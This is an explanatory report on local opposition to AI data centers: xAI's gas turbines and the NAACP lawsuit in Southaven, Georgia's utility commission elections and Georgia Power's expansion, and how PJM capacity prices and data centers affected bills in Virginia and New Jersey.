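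Measurements of the air itself are scarcer, and the two best-known sets come from Memphis in 2025. University of Tennessee researchers compared satellite readings from before and after xAI's arrival and found that peak nitrogen dioxide levels near the first Colossus had risen 79%, Time magazine reported. The average rose far less, and a few bad days can raise the peak that much. The city of Memphis commissioned its own tests that June, at three sites over two days, and reported no dangerous levels of the pollutants it checked. The Southern Environmental Law Center pointed out that the city did not test for ozone. Two days is also a short sampling period, since pollution levels change with the wind.

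Neither set covers the much larger fleet in Southaven. The July 2026 order will add some data, but it requires exhaust tests only for the 14 turbines with catalysts, which are the least likely to be a problem. When the board approved the permanent plant, a state official said no nearby residents would face unhealthy pollution levels from its 41 permitted turbines, according to Particle News' *Mississippi Regulators Approve xAI's 41-Turbine Gas Plant for Southaven Data Hubs*.

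The health claims rest on what doctors know about these pollutants in general. Nitrogen oxides and fine particles aggravate asthma and heart disease, and the area already had bad air. The American Lung Association gave both Shelby County and Southaven's DeSoto County an F for ozone, but its grades for Shelby cover 2022 to 2024, mostly before xAI came. The grades are a good reason to worry about adding a large new source of pollution, but they don't show what the turbines have done. Krystal Polk, whose family home faces the plant, told Gaffney, "We will be someone's study eventually," but counting any extra illness would take years of medical records.

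xAI's general answer is that it follows the rules and is cleaning up. Brent Mayo, who represents the company locally, said that it had worked with the EPA and state regulators to meet and exceed legal requirements, according to Tesla North's *Mississippi Board Grants xAI Permit For 41 Southaven Gas Turbines* (2026). In July the company said it was investing in new emission controls, silencers and quieter turbines, and that "we care deeply about being good neighbors".

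### The NAACP's lawsuit

The Clean Air Act lets private citizens sue a polluter when regulators won't. The NAACP gave notice in February 2026 and sued on April 14, asking the court to impose penalties and to shut the turbines down until xAI had permits. In May it asked for a preliminary injunction, an order that would stop the unpermitted pollution while the case continued. xAI added 32 of its 69 turbines after the suit began.

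On June 15 the Justice Department asked to join the case and have it dismissed, arguing that the suit threatened AI innovation and national security because the military uses Grok. A Pentagon official told the court that the military had used it in recent attacks on Iran (Route Fifty's *Department of Justice sides with Elon Musk's xAI in Southaven lawsuit* (2026)). In July the head of the EPA backed the motion, six months after the agency rejected the legal theory behind xAI's exemption. By October xAI was telling an appeals court in a brief that the military "relies on Grok for targeting operations in an ongoing military conflict" (Bot Mutiny's *xAI Tells Court Military Uses Grok for Targeting* (2026)).

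While all this was pending, the state issued a July order that barred xAI from adding temporary turbines after July 15 and set a retirement date for each one. This was the first cap on the fleet, and the lawsuit and publicity probably helped bring it about. But the order mostly repeated the previous year's 12-month limit, and it let 13 of the turbines with catalysts run up to five months past that limit because supply problems had delayed the permanent plant. The state also agreed in writing that xAI had broken no Mississippi air permit rules. Environmental groups objected that the deal allowed another year of illegal pollution, according to the Memphis Flyer's *Environmental Groups Call Out SpaceXAI and MDEQ Over Agreed Order*.

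xAI switched off the first 11 turbines by August 31, as the order required (SuperTalk Mississippi's *SpaceXAI shuts off 11 temporary turbines powering Southaven data center* (2026)). They had a capacity of 290 megawatts. In the week before the July 15 cutoff, though, xAI had brought in nine more with 270, so it lost almost nothing. Under the schedule, 58 temporary turbines could still be running in early December 2026.

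The opponents then won twice in court. On October 19, Judge Debra Brown ruled that the federal government could join the case but could not end it. The Justice Department filed a new complaint four days later. On October 30, Brown refused to dismiss the case at xAI's request and held that the turbines are not mobile sources under Mississippi's rules. She found that the state had told xAI that they were, but that the state's opinion did not bind the court (Stan, 2026, *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines*).

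The second ruling removes xAI's main defense, though Brown has not yet decided whether the company broke the law. xAI's reliance on the state's letter may still count in its favor if she sets penalties. By late November the court had not granted an injunction, and neither ruling had led to any turbines being shut down.

### Who uses the computers

Grok's training has moved to Colossus 2, and xAI now rents out much of its capacity. Its largest known customer is Anthropic, a competitor that makes the Claude models. Under a deal that SpaceX disclosed in May 2026 and that could run until May 2029, Anthropic pays $1.25 billion a month for about 325,000 GPUs across the two data centers. Gaffney puts the first Colossus at more than 220,000 GPUs and the second at over twice that, so Anthropic probably rents a little under half of the total.

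Cursor, a coding company that SpaceX agreed to buy in June 2026, trained its Composer model at Colossus 2. Reflection AI, an American startup that builds open models, has also rented chips there, according to Measured AI's *xAI's Colossus Cluster*. Opponents of Musk's turbines therefore also have to contend with the Pentagon's supplier and the computing needs of at least two other AI developers.

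In late October, Musk said that two more data centers, nicknamed Gun Range and Spam, would open in Southaven, one by the end of November and the other in December (Harress, 2026, *Two more SpaceXAI data centers planned for Southaven*).

### What opponents could still change

Once Colossus was running, opponents could affect how xAI powered it and the company's obligations to its neighbors, but they did not reduce the amount of computing done there. By December 2026, no permit ruling, appeal or lawsuit had visibly delayed the data centers. Suppliers, not opponents, delayed the permanent power plant.

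Timing explains much of this. Brown ruled on the exemption more than eight months after the NAACP's first notice, while a turbine on a trailer can arrive in a day. The size of the possible penalties explains some of the rest. The NAACP is seeking up to $124,426 a day for each violation. If the court counted one continuous violation from August 2025 to early December 2026, the maximum would be about $61 million, which Anthropic pays xAI in a day and a half. If it counted each turbine separately, the maximum would exceed $2 billion, enough to matter even to xAI, but courts seldom impose the maximum.

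Memphis did get some benefit from its bargaining, and now directs 25% of the property tax from xAI's sites, up to $100 million, to projects in nearby neighborhoods. It could do so partly because xAI, unusually, had not asked for a tax break. xAI had also promised to build an $80 million plant so that it could cool its computers with recycled wastewater, but it halted construction in April 2026. Memphis had no binding agreement to enforce, and the city attorney acknowledged to the council that the city was relying on "goodwill and corporate partnership". In August the council gave initial approval to a temporary pause on new data centers, which would not affect existing ones.

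The lawsuit may protect other communities more than those near xAI's sites. Abre' Conner, who leads the NAACP's environmental work, told Gaffney that the organization wanted to keep other technology companies from seeing xAI's approach as an option. A trial judge's ruling doesn't bind other courts, but together with the EPA's rule it makes relying on a fleet of unpermitted turbines riskier for other developers.

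In Southaven, opponents have two remaining chances to affect xAI's computing, the injunction and their challenge to the permit for the 41 permanent turbines. The last temporary turbines must stop by July 14, 2027. If the permit challenge succeeded before then, xAI could be short of legally permitted power for a campus that is already full of customers. It would presumably ask Mississippi for another extension, and the state has granted one before.

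## Georgia: power bills and the utility commission elections

Georgians elect their utility regulators, the five members of the Public Service Commission, whereas Southaven's residents had no vote on the state officials who let xAI run its turbines. In November 2025, Georgia voters removed both Republican commissioners on the ballot, and a year later they gave Democrats control of the commission for the first time in about 30 years. Both campaigns were mainly about electricity bills. Data centers had caused only part of the past increases, but Georgia Power, the state's largest electric utility, wanted to expand its power supply by about half, mostly to serve new data centers.

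### How a monopoly sets its prices

Households in Georgia Power's territory can't switch to another electric company, so the commission decides what Georgia Power may charge. The company may recover its running costs, such as fuel and wages. It may also recover what it spends on power plants and lines, gradually over their working lives, and earn a return on the amount customers haven't yet repaid, which goes to its lenders and shareholders. Because a utility profits from construction and not from fuel, it has a reason to build more than its customers need. The commission is responsible for checking each plan before construction starts.

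Suppose new plants cost $9.5 billion and last 40 years, and the commission allows an 8% return. In the first year, customers would repay about $240 million of the cost and pay another $760 million as the return, or about $1 billion in all. The yearly charge shrinks as customers pay off the plants, but they owe it even if the plants stand idle.

A utility that expects new data centers raises its demand forecast and asks the commission to approve more power plants. The commission later divides the cost among households, businesses and large users. The illustration below uses invented numbers. It subtracts what the data centers pay from the cost of $1 billion a year and divides the rest among 2.5 million households, leaving out other businesses for simplicity.

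| Data centers pay | Left for households | Effect on each household's yearly bill |
|---|---|---|
| $1.1 billion | A surplus of $100 million | $40 less |
| $800 million (80%) | $200 million | $80 more |
| $400 million (40%) | $600 million | $240 more |
| Nothing | $1 billion | $400 more |

Georgia Power promises, roughly, that data centers will pay more than the cost of the power plants built to serve them, and that the surplus will help cover the rest of the grid. Its critics worry that the company will build the plants and the data centers will never arrive.

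### What a data center has to sign

In January 2025, the five commissioners, all Republicans at the time, unanimously adopted a rule meant to prevent that outcome. It covers new customers that use more than 100 megawatts, according to the Georgia Public Service Commission's *PSC Approves Rule to Allow New Power Usage Terms for Data Centers* (2025). Georgia Power may charge these customers for the plants and lines they require, starting during construction. It may also set a minimum bill, which customers owe even if they use little electricity, and sign contracts for up to 15 years instead of five. The company must send each contract to the commission for review.

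In the illustration, data centers that had agreed to a minimum bill of $800 million a year would owe it even with their servers switched off, and each household would still pay $80 instead of $400. But a data center owes a minimum bill only after it signs a contract, so the rule does little if Georgia Power builds a plant for a customer that never signs one. The contracts can also end long before the plants wear out. Fifteen years into their 40-year life, the $9.5 billion plants would still have about $5.9 billion left to repay. If the data centers left then and nobody replaced them, the other customers would owe the remaining balance.

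### The November 2025 election

The commission had approved six price increases since late 2022, which together added $43 a month to the average household's bill. The causes included fuel prices, grid upgrades, expected growth in demand and Plant Vogtle, according to *How Georgia supercharged sleepy utility board elections* (Skibell, 2026). Vogtle is a nuclear plant near Augusta whose expansion cost $35 billion, nearly double the original budget. Data centers accounted for some of the expected growth in demand, but the commission had not yet approved most of the power plants intended to supply them.

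Georgians had not elected a commissioner since 2020, so no commissioner had lost a seat over the six increases. Elections had been suspended because of a lawsuit alleging that Georgia's way of choosing commissioners discriminated against Black voters. Brionté McCorkle, who filed the lawsuit, runs Georgia Conservation Voters, an environmental group that later led the campaign against the incumbents. When elections resumed on November 4, 2025, the two commission seats were the only statewide contests on the ballot.

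Alicia Johnson, a public health professional, beat Tim Echols, and Peter Hubbard, a clean energy specialist, beat Fitz Johnson. Both Democrats won by about 63% to 37%. About 1.56 million people voted in each race, roughly a third of the 2024 turnout.

The Democrats' allies campaigned on one subject, high power bills. Georgia Conservation Voters and its partners spent more than $3 million and contacted nearly 1.8 million voters under the slogan "They Raised Your Bill", according to the Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *How Georgia's PSC races are already changing the midterm landscape* (2025). Organizers also painted "power bills too high" on a bus and drove customers to a commission meeting, where the customers testified with their bills in hand. Republican Governor Brian Kemp's turnout operation spent more than $1 million.

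Data centers came up mostly as a reason bills might keep rising. Leila Meadows, a retired nurse who had voted for Donald Trump three times, voted for both Democrats. She told Skibell that she wanted a say in her rates and in "what's happening with the data centers". The Republicans did not argue that households should pay for data centers, and Echols had said in January that data centers would have to cover the cost of their own electricity. The candidates disagreed over whether voters could trust the commission to enforce that. Fortune (2025) reported that Hubbard accused the incumbents of "rubber-stamping" Georgia Power's plans.

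Republicans talked about keeping the grid reliable and attacked their opponents as "woke". Echols later questioned his own "full MAGA" approach and credited the Democrats with getting people to look at "that power bill".

### Other reasons the Democrats won

Atlanta held its mayoral election on the same day, which brought Democratic voters to the polls while turnout was low in Republican areas. This gave the Democrats an advantage (AJC, 2025), but they would have won even without the votes from five heavily Democratic counties in metro Atlanta.

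The national mood is harder to rule out. The federal government had been shut down for more than a month, and Democrats also won the governorships of Virginia and New Jersey that night. In Georgia, the two Democratic candidates did better than Kamala Harris had in 2024 in 157 of 159 counties (AJC, 2025), and they carried 22 counties that Trump had won. A national backlash would produce a swing that uniform. Many rural Georgians buy their power from cooperatives, whose prices the commission doesn't set, so anger at Georgia Power can't fully explain why Democrats gained almost everywhere.

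Individual voters gave both explanations. Tim Christie told the AJC that he knew people who had no idea what the commission did but saw the election as a way to protest against Trump. Bill Adams, an 80-year-old lifelong Republican, said he had voted against the incumbents in protest and did not plan to back any Democrats the next year. Bobby Baker, whose commission victory in 1992 began the Republicans' rise in Georgia, called the contests "mainly pocketbook elections".

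Power bills probably did more than the national mood to get people to vote in such an obscure race, since the campaign spent its money telling them what the commission was. The result is weaker evidence of opposition to data centers in particular, because voters angry about Plant Vogtle and voters worried about data centers would have voted the same way.

### Ten gigawatts before the handover

The losing commissioners kept their seats until January, so they were still in office for the commission's biggest decision of the year, on whether Georgia Power could add about 10,000 megawatts to its existing 22,000. Two environmental groups asked the commission to wait so that the new members could take part (AJC, 2025). The commission approved the whole plan 5–0 on December 19, according to *Georgia regulators approve 50% power capacity boost* (Amy, 2025).

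The plan rested on a forecast that had grown quickly. In 2022 Georgia Power expected to need 400 more megawatts over seven years. The figure rose to 6,600 by 2023 and 8,500 by 2025, according to the Georgia Public Service Commission's *2025 Data Center Fact Sheet* (2025).

The commission's own staff had doubted the forecast. According to St. John, in *Georgia’s lame-duck utility commission OKs massive, pricey gas buildout*, they recommended in November that the commission immediately approve only about 3,100 megawatts, the amount justified by signed data center contracts, and another 4,300 if more data centers signed by March 2026. The staff expected the full plan to add about $20 a month to the average household's bill, and more if the data centers did not materialize. They then settled with Georgia Power on terms that allowed the full amount.

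Georgia Power told investors it would spend $16.3 billion on its own plants and batteries under the plan. Customers repay that sum plus a return. Baker said the final cost could be several times higher once financing and fuel are included, according to Axios' *Debate heats up over Georgia Power's data center power plan* (2025). Skibell cites an estimate of $60 billion.

Environmental groups asked the new commission to reconsider part of the expansion, arguing that ordinary customers could pay for it (Cobb County Courier's *Advocates ask regulators to reconsider Georgia Power expansion* (2026)). In February 2026 the commission rejected the request 3–2, with the three remaining Republicans outvoting Hubbard and Johnson.

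Some of the missing customers later appeared. In July, OpenAI announced a $20 billion campus near Savannah that would draw up to 3,200 megawatts, nearly a third of what the commission had approved in December. This makes the worst case in the illustration less likely, but a large part of the bet now depends on one company.

The commission's staff approved OpenAI's power contract in August, about an hour before the deadline for objecting. It was the seventh deal under the rule for large users, according to *Georgia Power deal to power OpenAI data center is approved* (Kann and Swartz, 2026). Georgia Power promised not to collect the lost revenue from other customers if OpenAI or another data center ended its contract early. On paper, this closes one of the biggest gaps in the original rule, but it doesn't cover customers that leave after their contracts run the full term.

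The company also promised to put $15 a month of "downward pressure" on the average household's bill from 2029 to 2031, up from an earlier promise of $8.50. Bills could still rise under this promise. If a household's bill would otherwise have gone up by $25 a month, it would go up by $10. The promise will be hard to check because nobody can observe what bills would otherwise have been. Liz Coyle of Georgia Watch, a consumer group, saw some benefit in the deal but said it was "full of 'ifs'" that could still shift costs to other customers.

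Outsiders couldn't check the contract either, because the public version was redacted. The Southern Alliance for Clean Energy, which campaigns for renewable power, objected to the secrecy (Winckler, in *Georgia PSC Approves Secret OpenAI Contract*). The Democratic commissioners had also called the deal risky for residential customers (Kann, 2026, in *Georgia Power deal to serve $20B OpenAI data center*).

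The Democrats were a minority on the commission, but it was paying more attention to these costs. In July 2026, it began investigating how data centers and other large users pay for fuel, The Current (2026) reported. The commission had frozen Georgia Power's base rates through 2028, but fuel is charged separately, so households' fuel charges could still have risen during the freeze.

### Control of the commission in 2026

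Hubbard's first term lasted only a year because of the delayed elections, so he faced Fitz Johnson again on November 3, 2026. Shelia Edwards, a Democratic business owner, ran against Josh Tolbert, an engineer, for a seat that a Republican was leaving. This time data centers were a central issue alongside power bills, as the Washington Examiner's *Georgia Democrats turn data center backlash into fight for utility commission control* described before the vote.

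*Georgia Democrats take PSC majority, setting up power bill fights* (Swartz, 2026) reports that outside groups spent more than $5 million on the two races. Pro-industry groups spent more than $3 million supporting Tolbert, and climate groups raised more than $2 million for the Democrats. Hubbard won 56% to 44% and Edwards won 55% to 45%, which gave Democrats a 3–2 majority on the commission.

Democrats also won every other statewide office in Georgia that day (Sanders, 2026, *Democrats win more statewide Georgia elections after 20-year wait*). Most of those offices have little to do with electricity, so Democrats may have won the commission seats because voters favored the party across the ballot. Ruddock (2026), in *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost*, sees the elections as a defeat for the industry but cautions that statewide victories rarely depend on a single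 issue.

Hubbard beat Johnson by 26 points in 2025 and by 13 in 2026, while the number of voters rose from 1.56 million to 4.15 million. The unusual timing in 2025 probably inflated the Democrats' margin, either because fewer Republicans turned out or because power bills got more attention with no other statewide race to discuss. Georgia Power also lowered its bills over the summer of 2026, which may have lost Hubbard some votes. Still, 13 points is a large margin in a state that Trump won by two in 2024.

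The first Georgia result had already prompted Alabama Republicans to introduce a bill to have their state's utility commissioners appointed rather than elected, but it failed. Only ten states elect their commissioners, and nine of them held commission elections in 2026. *Blue Wave Trickled Down to Little-Known Utility Commissions* (Krugman, 2026) reports that Democrats also won some commission seats in other Republican-leaning states that November.

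### What the new majority can change

The Democrats take control in January 2027, more than a year after the commission approved the expansion. They could amend that approval, but Georgia Power could still recover from customers whatever it had spent by then, according to Jennifer Whitfield, a lawyer at the Southern Environmental Law Center, which opposed the plan. The longer construction continues, the less the new majority could save customers by canceling unfinished plants.

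The new members have the most power over plants that Georgia Power has not yet started. They can make the company update its forecast, and they can withdraw approval for plants meant to serve data centers that have not signed contracts. Canary Media's *New Dem regulators plan to take on Georgia Power’s data center gas* reports that the new members are targeting the gas plants in the expansion. Hubbard also plans to hold hearings on why bills are high and how to lower them, and to examine new requests to build plants or change prices more closely (Fortune's *Democrats just won control of Georgia Power’s regulator for the first time* (2026)).

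He has been careful not to promise too much, saying that a Democratic majority "can't un-ring the bell of Plant Vogtle" (95.5 WSB, *New Democratic majority on Georgia PSC could bring changes to utility bills*, 2026). Chris Womack, who runs Georgia Power's parent company, told investors that the rate freeze and data center revenue gave the company a strong case to put to the new commissioners.

The signed contracts will be harder to change than the rule they were signed under. The majority could set stricter terms for future customers, such as contracts that last as long as the plants, or require Georgia Power to publish more of each deal. It will also decide the next general price case, due in 2028, when the company has to show how it will deliver the promised $15. No Democratic seat is up for election before 2030, so the majority should last through that decision.

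Hubbard says data centers can benefit Georgia if they cover the extra costs they create, and he doesn't want to keep them out. Keisha Lance Bottoms, the Democrat elected governor on the same day, has gone further and called for a pause on building them.

Charging data centers the full cost of their power would protect households but would probably not deter many AI companies. At an assumed price of $80 a megawatt-hour, a megawatt of power running all year costs about $700,000. Cleanview estimates that an AI data center can earn $10 million to $12 million from the same megawatt, so even a doubled electricity price would take only a small part of the revenue. Refusing to approve new power plants could slow an AI company down much more, because the company might have to wait years for power. The risk for the commission is that a company unwilling to wait could bring its own gas turbines, as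 xAI did in Memphis.

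## Virginia and New Jersey: the November 2025 elections

On the day Georgians voted out two utility commissioners, Virginia and New Jersey elected Democratic governors who had campaigned on the cost of living, including electricity. In Virginia, Abigail Spanberger beat the Republican lieutenant governor, Winsome Earle-Sears, by about 15 points. In New Jersey, Mikie Sherrill beat Jack Ciattarelli, who had lost the 2021 race by about three points, by about 14 points.

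Electricity was the bigger issue in New Jersey, even though the state has few data centers. *Are Data Centers Raising New Jersey's Electric Bills?* (Garimella, 2026) counts 50 in operation there and 552 in Virginia. But both states belong to the same regional power market, so a new data center in Virginia can raise bills in New Jersey.

### What the candidates promised

New Jersey's electricity bills rose by 17% to 20% on June 1, 2025. Sherrill promised to declare a state of emergency over utility costs on her first day in office and to freeze rates. Ciattarelli also campaigned on bills, but he blamed the energy policies of the outgoing Democratic governor, Phil Murphy, who had relied heavily on offshore wind. A voter angry about electricity prices could therefore have chosen either candidate.

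In Virginia, Spanberger said data centers should pay their fair share of power costs, as part of a wider plan that also covered housing and health care. She did not propose to stop companies from building them. Earle-Sears blamed rising power bills on the state's 2020 clean energy law.

### How a forecast raises a bill

PJM Interconnection runs the grid and the wholesale power market for 13 states and Washington, D.C., home to about 67 million people. Suppliers in this market buy electricity as their customers use it. They also pay for capacity, a power plant's promise to be available when demand is highest. PJM sets the price of capacity in an auction, normally three years ahead but recently two years or less.

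Before each auction, PJM forecasts peak demand and adds a safety margin. Plant owners then offer their capacity at a price. PJM accepts the cheapest offers first, and the last offer it needs sets the price for every plant. Suppose it needs 100 plants of equal size and the last offer it accepts is $50. PJM pays each plant $50, or $5,000 in total. If a forecast of new data centers raises the requirement to 102 plants and the last offer is $150, PJM pays each plant $150, or $15,300 in total, so a 2% increase in demand roughly triples the cost.

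Real auctions are more complicated but have shown the same pattern. PJM's independent market monitor estimated that data centers increased the amount of capacity PJM bought in the July 2025 auction by only 0.7% but increased the total cost by 82%. *An Investigation of PJM's Capacity Market* (Lahvis, Kogishi and colleagues, 2026), a report for New Jersey's utility regulator, cites these estimates.

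A household's share of the cost depends on how much power it uses when the whole grid is busiest. Suppose a New Jersey home draws 3 kilowatts (0.003 megawatts) at those times, with the air conditioning on. From June 2025 the price was $269.92 per megawatt per day, so the home's yearly cost was:

0.003 × $269.92 × 365 = $296

A year earlier, the price in New Jersey had been $53.60 and the same home would have owed $59. The difference is about $20 a month, or 18% of a $110 bill, close to the increase New Jersey customers saw that June. The table repeats the calculation with later prices from PJM's *2028/2029 Base Residual Auction Report* (2026).

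| Twelve months from June | Price per megawatt-day | Home's cost per year | Per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $53.60 | $59 | $5 |
| 2025 | $269.92 | $296 | $25 |
| 2026 | $329.17 | $360 | $30 |
| 2027 | $333.44 | $365 | $30 |
| 2028 | $325.00 | $356 | $30 |

The calculation is approximate because PJM adjusts each supplier's share and suppliers may spread the cost over several years.

The last three prices barely differ because each reached a price cap. Pennsylvania's Democratic governor, Josh Shapiro, negotiated the cap with PJM before the 2025 elections. The market monitor estimated that the cap saved customers $13.1 billion in its first two auctions, according to the trade publication Utility Dive. PJM has since extended the cap through the auction for the year beginning in June 2029.

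New Jersey households are fully exposed to these prices because their suppliers buy capacity through PJM. Virginians are partly protected because Dominion, the state's largest utility, owns many power plants and so receives the auction price as well as paying it. But Dominion's customers pay for its new plants and power lines through regulated rates, much as Georgia Power's customers do.

### Do data centers raise bills?

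The strongest evidence that they do comes from Monitoring Analytics, the company that serves as the market monitor. It recalculates each auction as if there were no data centers, existing or forecast, and compares the result with the actual cost. For the auction behind the June 2025 increase, the difference was about $9.3 billion, or 63% of the total. For the example home, that would be about $15 of the $25 a month it paid for capacity.

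The monitor attributes $29.4 billion of the $63.6 billion in capacity costs from the last four auctions to data centers, or 46%, according to Utility Dive's *Data centers drove $6.3B in PJM capacity auction costs* (2026). Their share had fallen to 38% by the July 2026 auction, but this doesn't mean they were putting less pressure on the grid, because the cap limits the actual price and so narrows the gap between the two calculations.

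Many of these data centers don't exist yet. In the December 2025 auction, unbuilt ones accounted for $6.2 billion of the $6.5 billion that the monitor attributed to data centers. If developers cancel them, customers will have paid for capacity they didn't need.

The monitor's method removes the data centers but keeps the supply of power plants the same, which is a weakness. Without the expected growth in demand, some owners might have closed old plants, and the price might have risen anyway. Before the first of these auctions, PJM also changed how it rates plants' reliability, which reduced the capacity it could count.

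Boswall, Knuhtsen and Ontiveros (2026) put more of the blame on PJM in *Full of Cold Air*. They work for SemiAnalysis, a research firm that sells data on AI infrastructure, and estimate that errors in PJM's model cost customers $12 billion between 2025 and 2027. That estimate and the monitor's could both be right. When capacity is scarce, either lower demand or more supply would cut the price sharply, so the amounts attributed to different causes can add up to more than the whole bill.

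The monitor's percentages also apply only to capacity, which made up 15.8% of PJM's wholesale power costs in 2025, up from 6.5% the year before. Data centers accounted for 9% of all wholesale costs in the first part of 2026 (Howland, 2026, *Data center load made up 9% of PJM wholesale costs*). A household's bill also includes charges from outside the wholesale market, such as those for local wires and meters.

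In September 2025, Bloomberg reported that wholesale electricity in areas near data centers cost as much as 267% more than five years earlier. Campaigners and politicians often repeated this as if household bills had risen by 267%, and that confusion helped make the figure famous. It was the largest increase Bloomberg found, covered a single month, and was measured against 2020, when the pandemic had pushed prices down. Fuel prices and congested power lines also affect electricity prices in these areas, so closeness to a data center doesn't show what caused an increase.

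### Why some studies find lower prices

Much of what customers pay for electricity covers power plants and lines, which cost about the same no matter how much electricity they deliver. Suppose a utility spends $1 billion a year on this equipment and sells 10 billion kilowatt-hours, so its customers pay 10 cents per kilowatt-hour for it. If data centers buy another 2 billion kilowatt-hours and the utility can deliver them without building anything, that charge falls to 8.3 cents.

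Watten, Bistline and Blanford (2026), in *Have Data Centers Raised Your Electric Bill?*, find that this is roughly what happened across the United States from 2015 to 2024. They estimate that a 10% increase in a state's data center capacity lowered average residential prices by about 0.4%. For the average customer, capacity growth from 2019 to 2024 would have reduced prices by about 6%. Two of the three authors work for the Electric Power Research Institute, which is largely funded by utilities.

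Simply comparing electricity prices across states would be misleading because developers look for places with cheap power. Watten and colleagues instead used the length of highway that a 1947 federal plan assigned to each state. This mileage helps predict where companies put data centers, and the researchers argue that, after accounting for population and economic output, it affects electricity prices only through data centers. The method depends on that assumption, which nobody can fully test. The mileage is also a fairly weak predictor, though their main statistical test allows for that.

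Garimella describes a Rutgers University study that matched 2,277 data centers with household electricity spending in 22,834 ZIP codes from 2014 to 2024. A nearby data center was associated with an increase of about $2 a month, but the association disappeared when the researchers controlled for other factors and compared utility territories. Comparing neighboring ZIP codes can't detect the region-wide price increases that a PJM auction causes, and the data end before the June 2025 increase.

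The studies that find little or no harm therefore mostly describe a period when the grid had room for more customers. PJM no longer has that room. Its last two auctions each fell more than 6,500 megawatts short of the target, and Watten and colleagues warn that supply constraints could reverse their result.

High prices should eventually attract new power plants, which would bring prices down again, but this has hardly begun. The July 2026 auction cost $16.4 billion and secured only about 525 megawatts from new plants and upgrades. Garimella estimates that a new power plant takes six or seven years to build, and a data center only two or three.

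### Who pays for the grid

The effect on households also depends on how regulators divide the cost. In 2024, Virginia's legislative auditor found that the rates data centers were paying covered the full cost of serving them. It still expected everyone's costs to rise as the industry grew, by $14 to $37 a month for a typical Dominion household by 2040, before inflation.

Three weeks after the 2025 election, Virginia's utility commission created a separate rate class for Dominion customers that use 25 megawatts or more. They must sign 14-year contracts and pay for at least 85% of the lines and 60% of the generation they reserve, even if they use less. Spanberger's victory didn't produce the rule, since the commission had been considering the case for months and she had not yet taken office.

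Minimum payments help most with the cost of plants and lines built for data centers, but they don't prevent data centers from bidding up the price of power for everyone else. Zhou, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Data-center growth impacts household electricity costs more through wholesale prices*, modeled both effects in Texas. They assumed developers would complete 371 announced projects by 2030, with a total demand of 38.9 gigawatts. In their main case, residential costs rose by 1.64 cents per kilowatt-hour in summer, or about $16 a month for a home using 1,000 kilowatt-hours. Higher wholesale prices caused 68% of the increase and new transmission the rest, so most of the increase would have remained even if data centers had paid for all the new lines.

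The increase fell to 0.92 cents when the model allowed new gas plants beside the data centers. Households across Texas would pay less, but people living near the plants would be exposed to the exhaust, as they have been in Southaven. The forecast also depends on developers finishing everything they have announced. With only three-quarters of the data center demand, the wholesale part of the increase was about a third smaller.

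Axios' *Data centers will cause higher electricity prices, study finds* (2025) reports a national forecast from North Carolina State University and Carnegie Mellon University that data centers will raise average bills by 8% through 2030, and by up to 25% in northern Virginia. Like the Texas result, this is a projection, so it can't show what had happened to bills by November 2025. For New Jersey, the auction results are better evidence, and they suggest that data centers were a major cause of that summer's increase, though Boswall and colleagues argue reasonably that PJM made it worse.

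### A data center vote or a cost-of-living vote?

In exit polls, about half of Virginia's voters named the economy as the most important issue, while most New Jersey voters chose taxes or the economy. About six in ten New Jersey voters also called electricity costs a major problem where they lived, but that result doesn't show whom they blamed.

The size of the swing also suggests a broader cause than data centers. Kamala Harris won each state by about six points in 2024, and Spanberger improved on that margin by about nine points and Sherrill by about eight. If opposition to data centers had decided these elections, the swing should have been much larger in Virginia, where far more people live near one. Virginia also has many federal workers, and the Trump administration's job cuts and the government shutdown gave them other reasons to vote for a Democrat.

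Data centers mattered more in some contests for Virginia's House of Delegates. John McAuliff, a former climate adviser in the Biden White House, made them a central subject of his campaign in parts of Loudoun and Fauquier counties. He beat the Republican incumbent, Geary Higgins, by about two points. The issue may well have decided a race that close, but Democrats gained 13 seats in the House that day, many in districts where data centers were not a major issue, so McAuliff might have won on the statewide swing alone.

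In neighboring Prince William County, Delegate Josh Thomas, a Democrat, won re-election after sponsoring a bill on the effects of large data centers on nearby homes, which the Republican governor, Glenn Youngkin, had vetoed. Another Democrat, George Stewart, won a special election for the county board seat that covers the Digital Gateway site. He succeeded Bob Weir, a Republican who had held the seat until his death and had been one of the project's main opponents. Stewart was also critical of data centers.

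Warrenton, a town in Fauquier County, offers clearer evidence. The town changed its zoning in 2021 to allow data centers, and in February 2023 the council voted 4–3 to approve a permit for an Amazon data center. A local group, Citizens for Fauquier County, sued, and it campaigned against the members who had voted yes. None of those who ran again in November 2024 kept their seats. Party labels don't appear on the ballot in Virginia's town elections, and voters knew how each member had voted on the project. In 2025 the new council removed data centers from the uses allowed under the town's zoning. That change blocks future projects but doesn't by itself cancel a permit already granted, so Amazon's opponents still needed the courts.

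The 2025 governor's races were mainly votes about the cost of living. Candidates could plausibly blame data centers for one of those costs and argue that the companies behind them should pay it. Voters seem to have judged candidates on the issue of data centers mostly where a project was nearby.

### What the winners did

At her inauguration in January 2026, Sherrill signed an order freezing electricity rates. In July she signed laws that require special rates for data centers, aim to reduce the profits of transmission line owners, and give the state more control over some line projects (Howland, 2026, *New Jersey increases transmission oversight in 'affordability' push*). The special rates cover new and existing data centers of at least 50 megawatts (Lutz, 2026, *New Jersey lawmakers send data center tariff bill to governor*). Regulators were still working on the details in the fall, including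 what a developer would owe if its project failed (Knapp, 2026, *Who will pay for data centers' growing electricity demands in NJ?*).

In August Sherrill ended a $500 million tax credit program for data centers and required them to report their water and electricity use. But she opposes a statewide moratorium and wants towns to decide for themselves, Kahn (2026) reported in *Sherrill*.

These measures can do little about the main cause of New Jersey's exposure, because a special rate applies only inside the state and most of the data centers pushing up PJM's prices are elsewhere. Customers also got a $25 credit on their August bills, less than the example home pays for capacity in a month. In early December, Sherrill said her policies would eventually save customers $1 billion a year, but she did not promise another freeze (Warren, 2026, *NJ Gov. Sherrill warns utilities to keep rates stable*).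 One utility has already proposed an increase of about 8% for 2028.

In Virginia, Spanberger's first executive order told state agencies to look for ways to lower living costs. Lawmakers later approved what appears to be the first American tax tied directly to data centers' electricity use, according to *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (Faivre and Cen, 2026). Faivre and Cen argue that such taxes could push AI companies to train and run models more efficiently without necessarily reducing the number of data centers. Companies could also move their computing somewhere with lower taxes.

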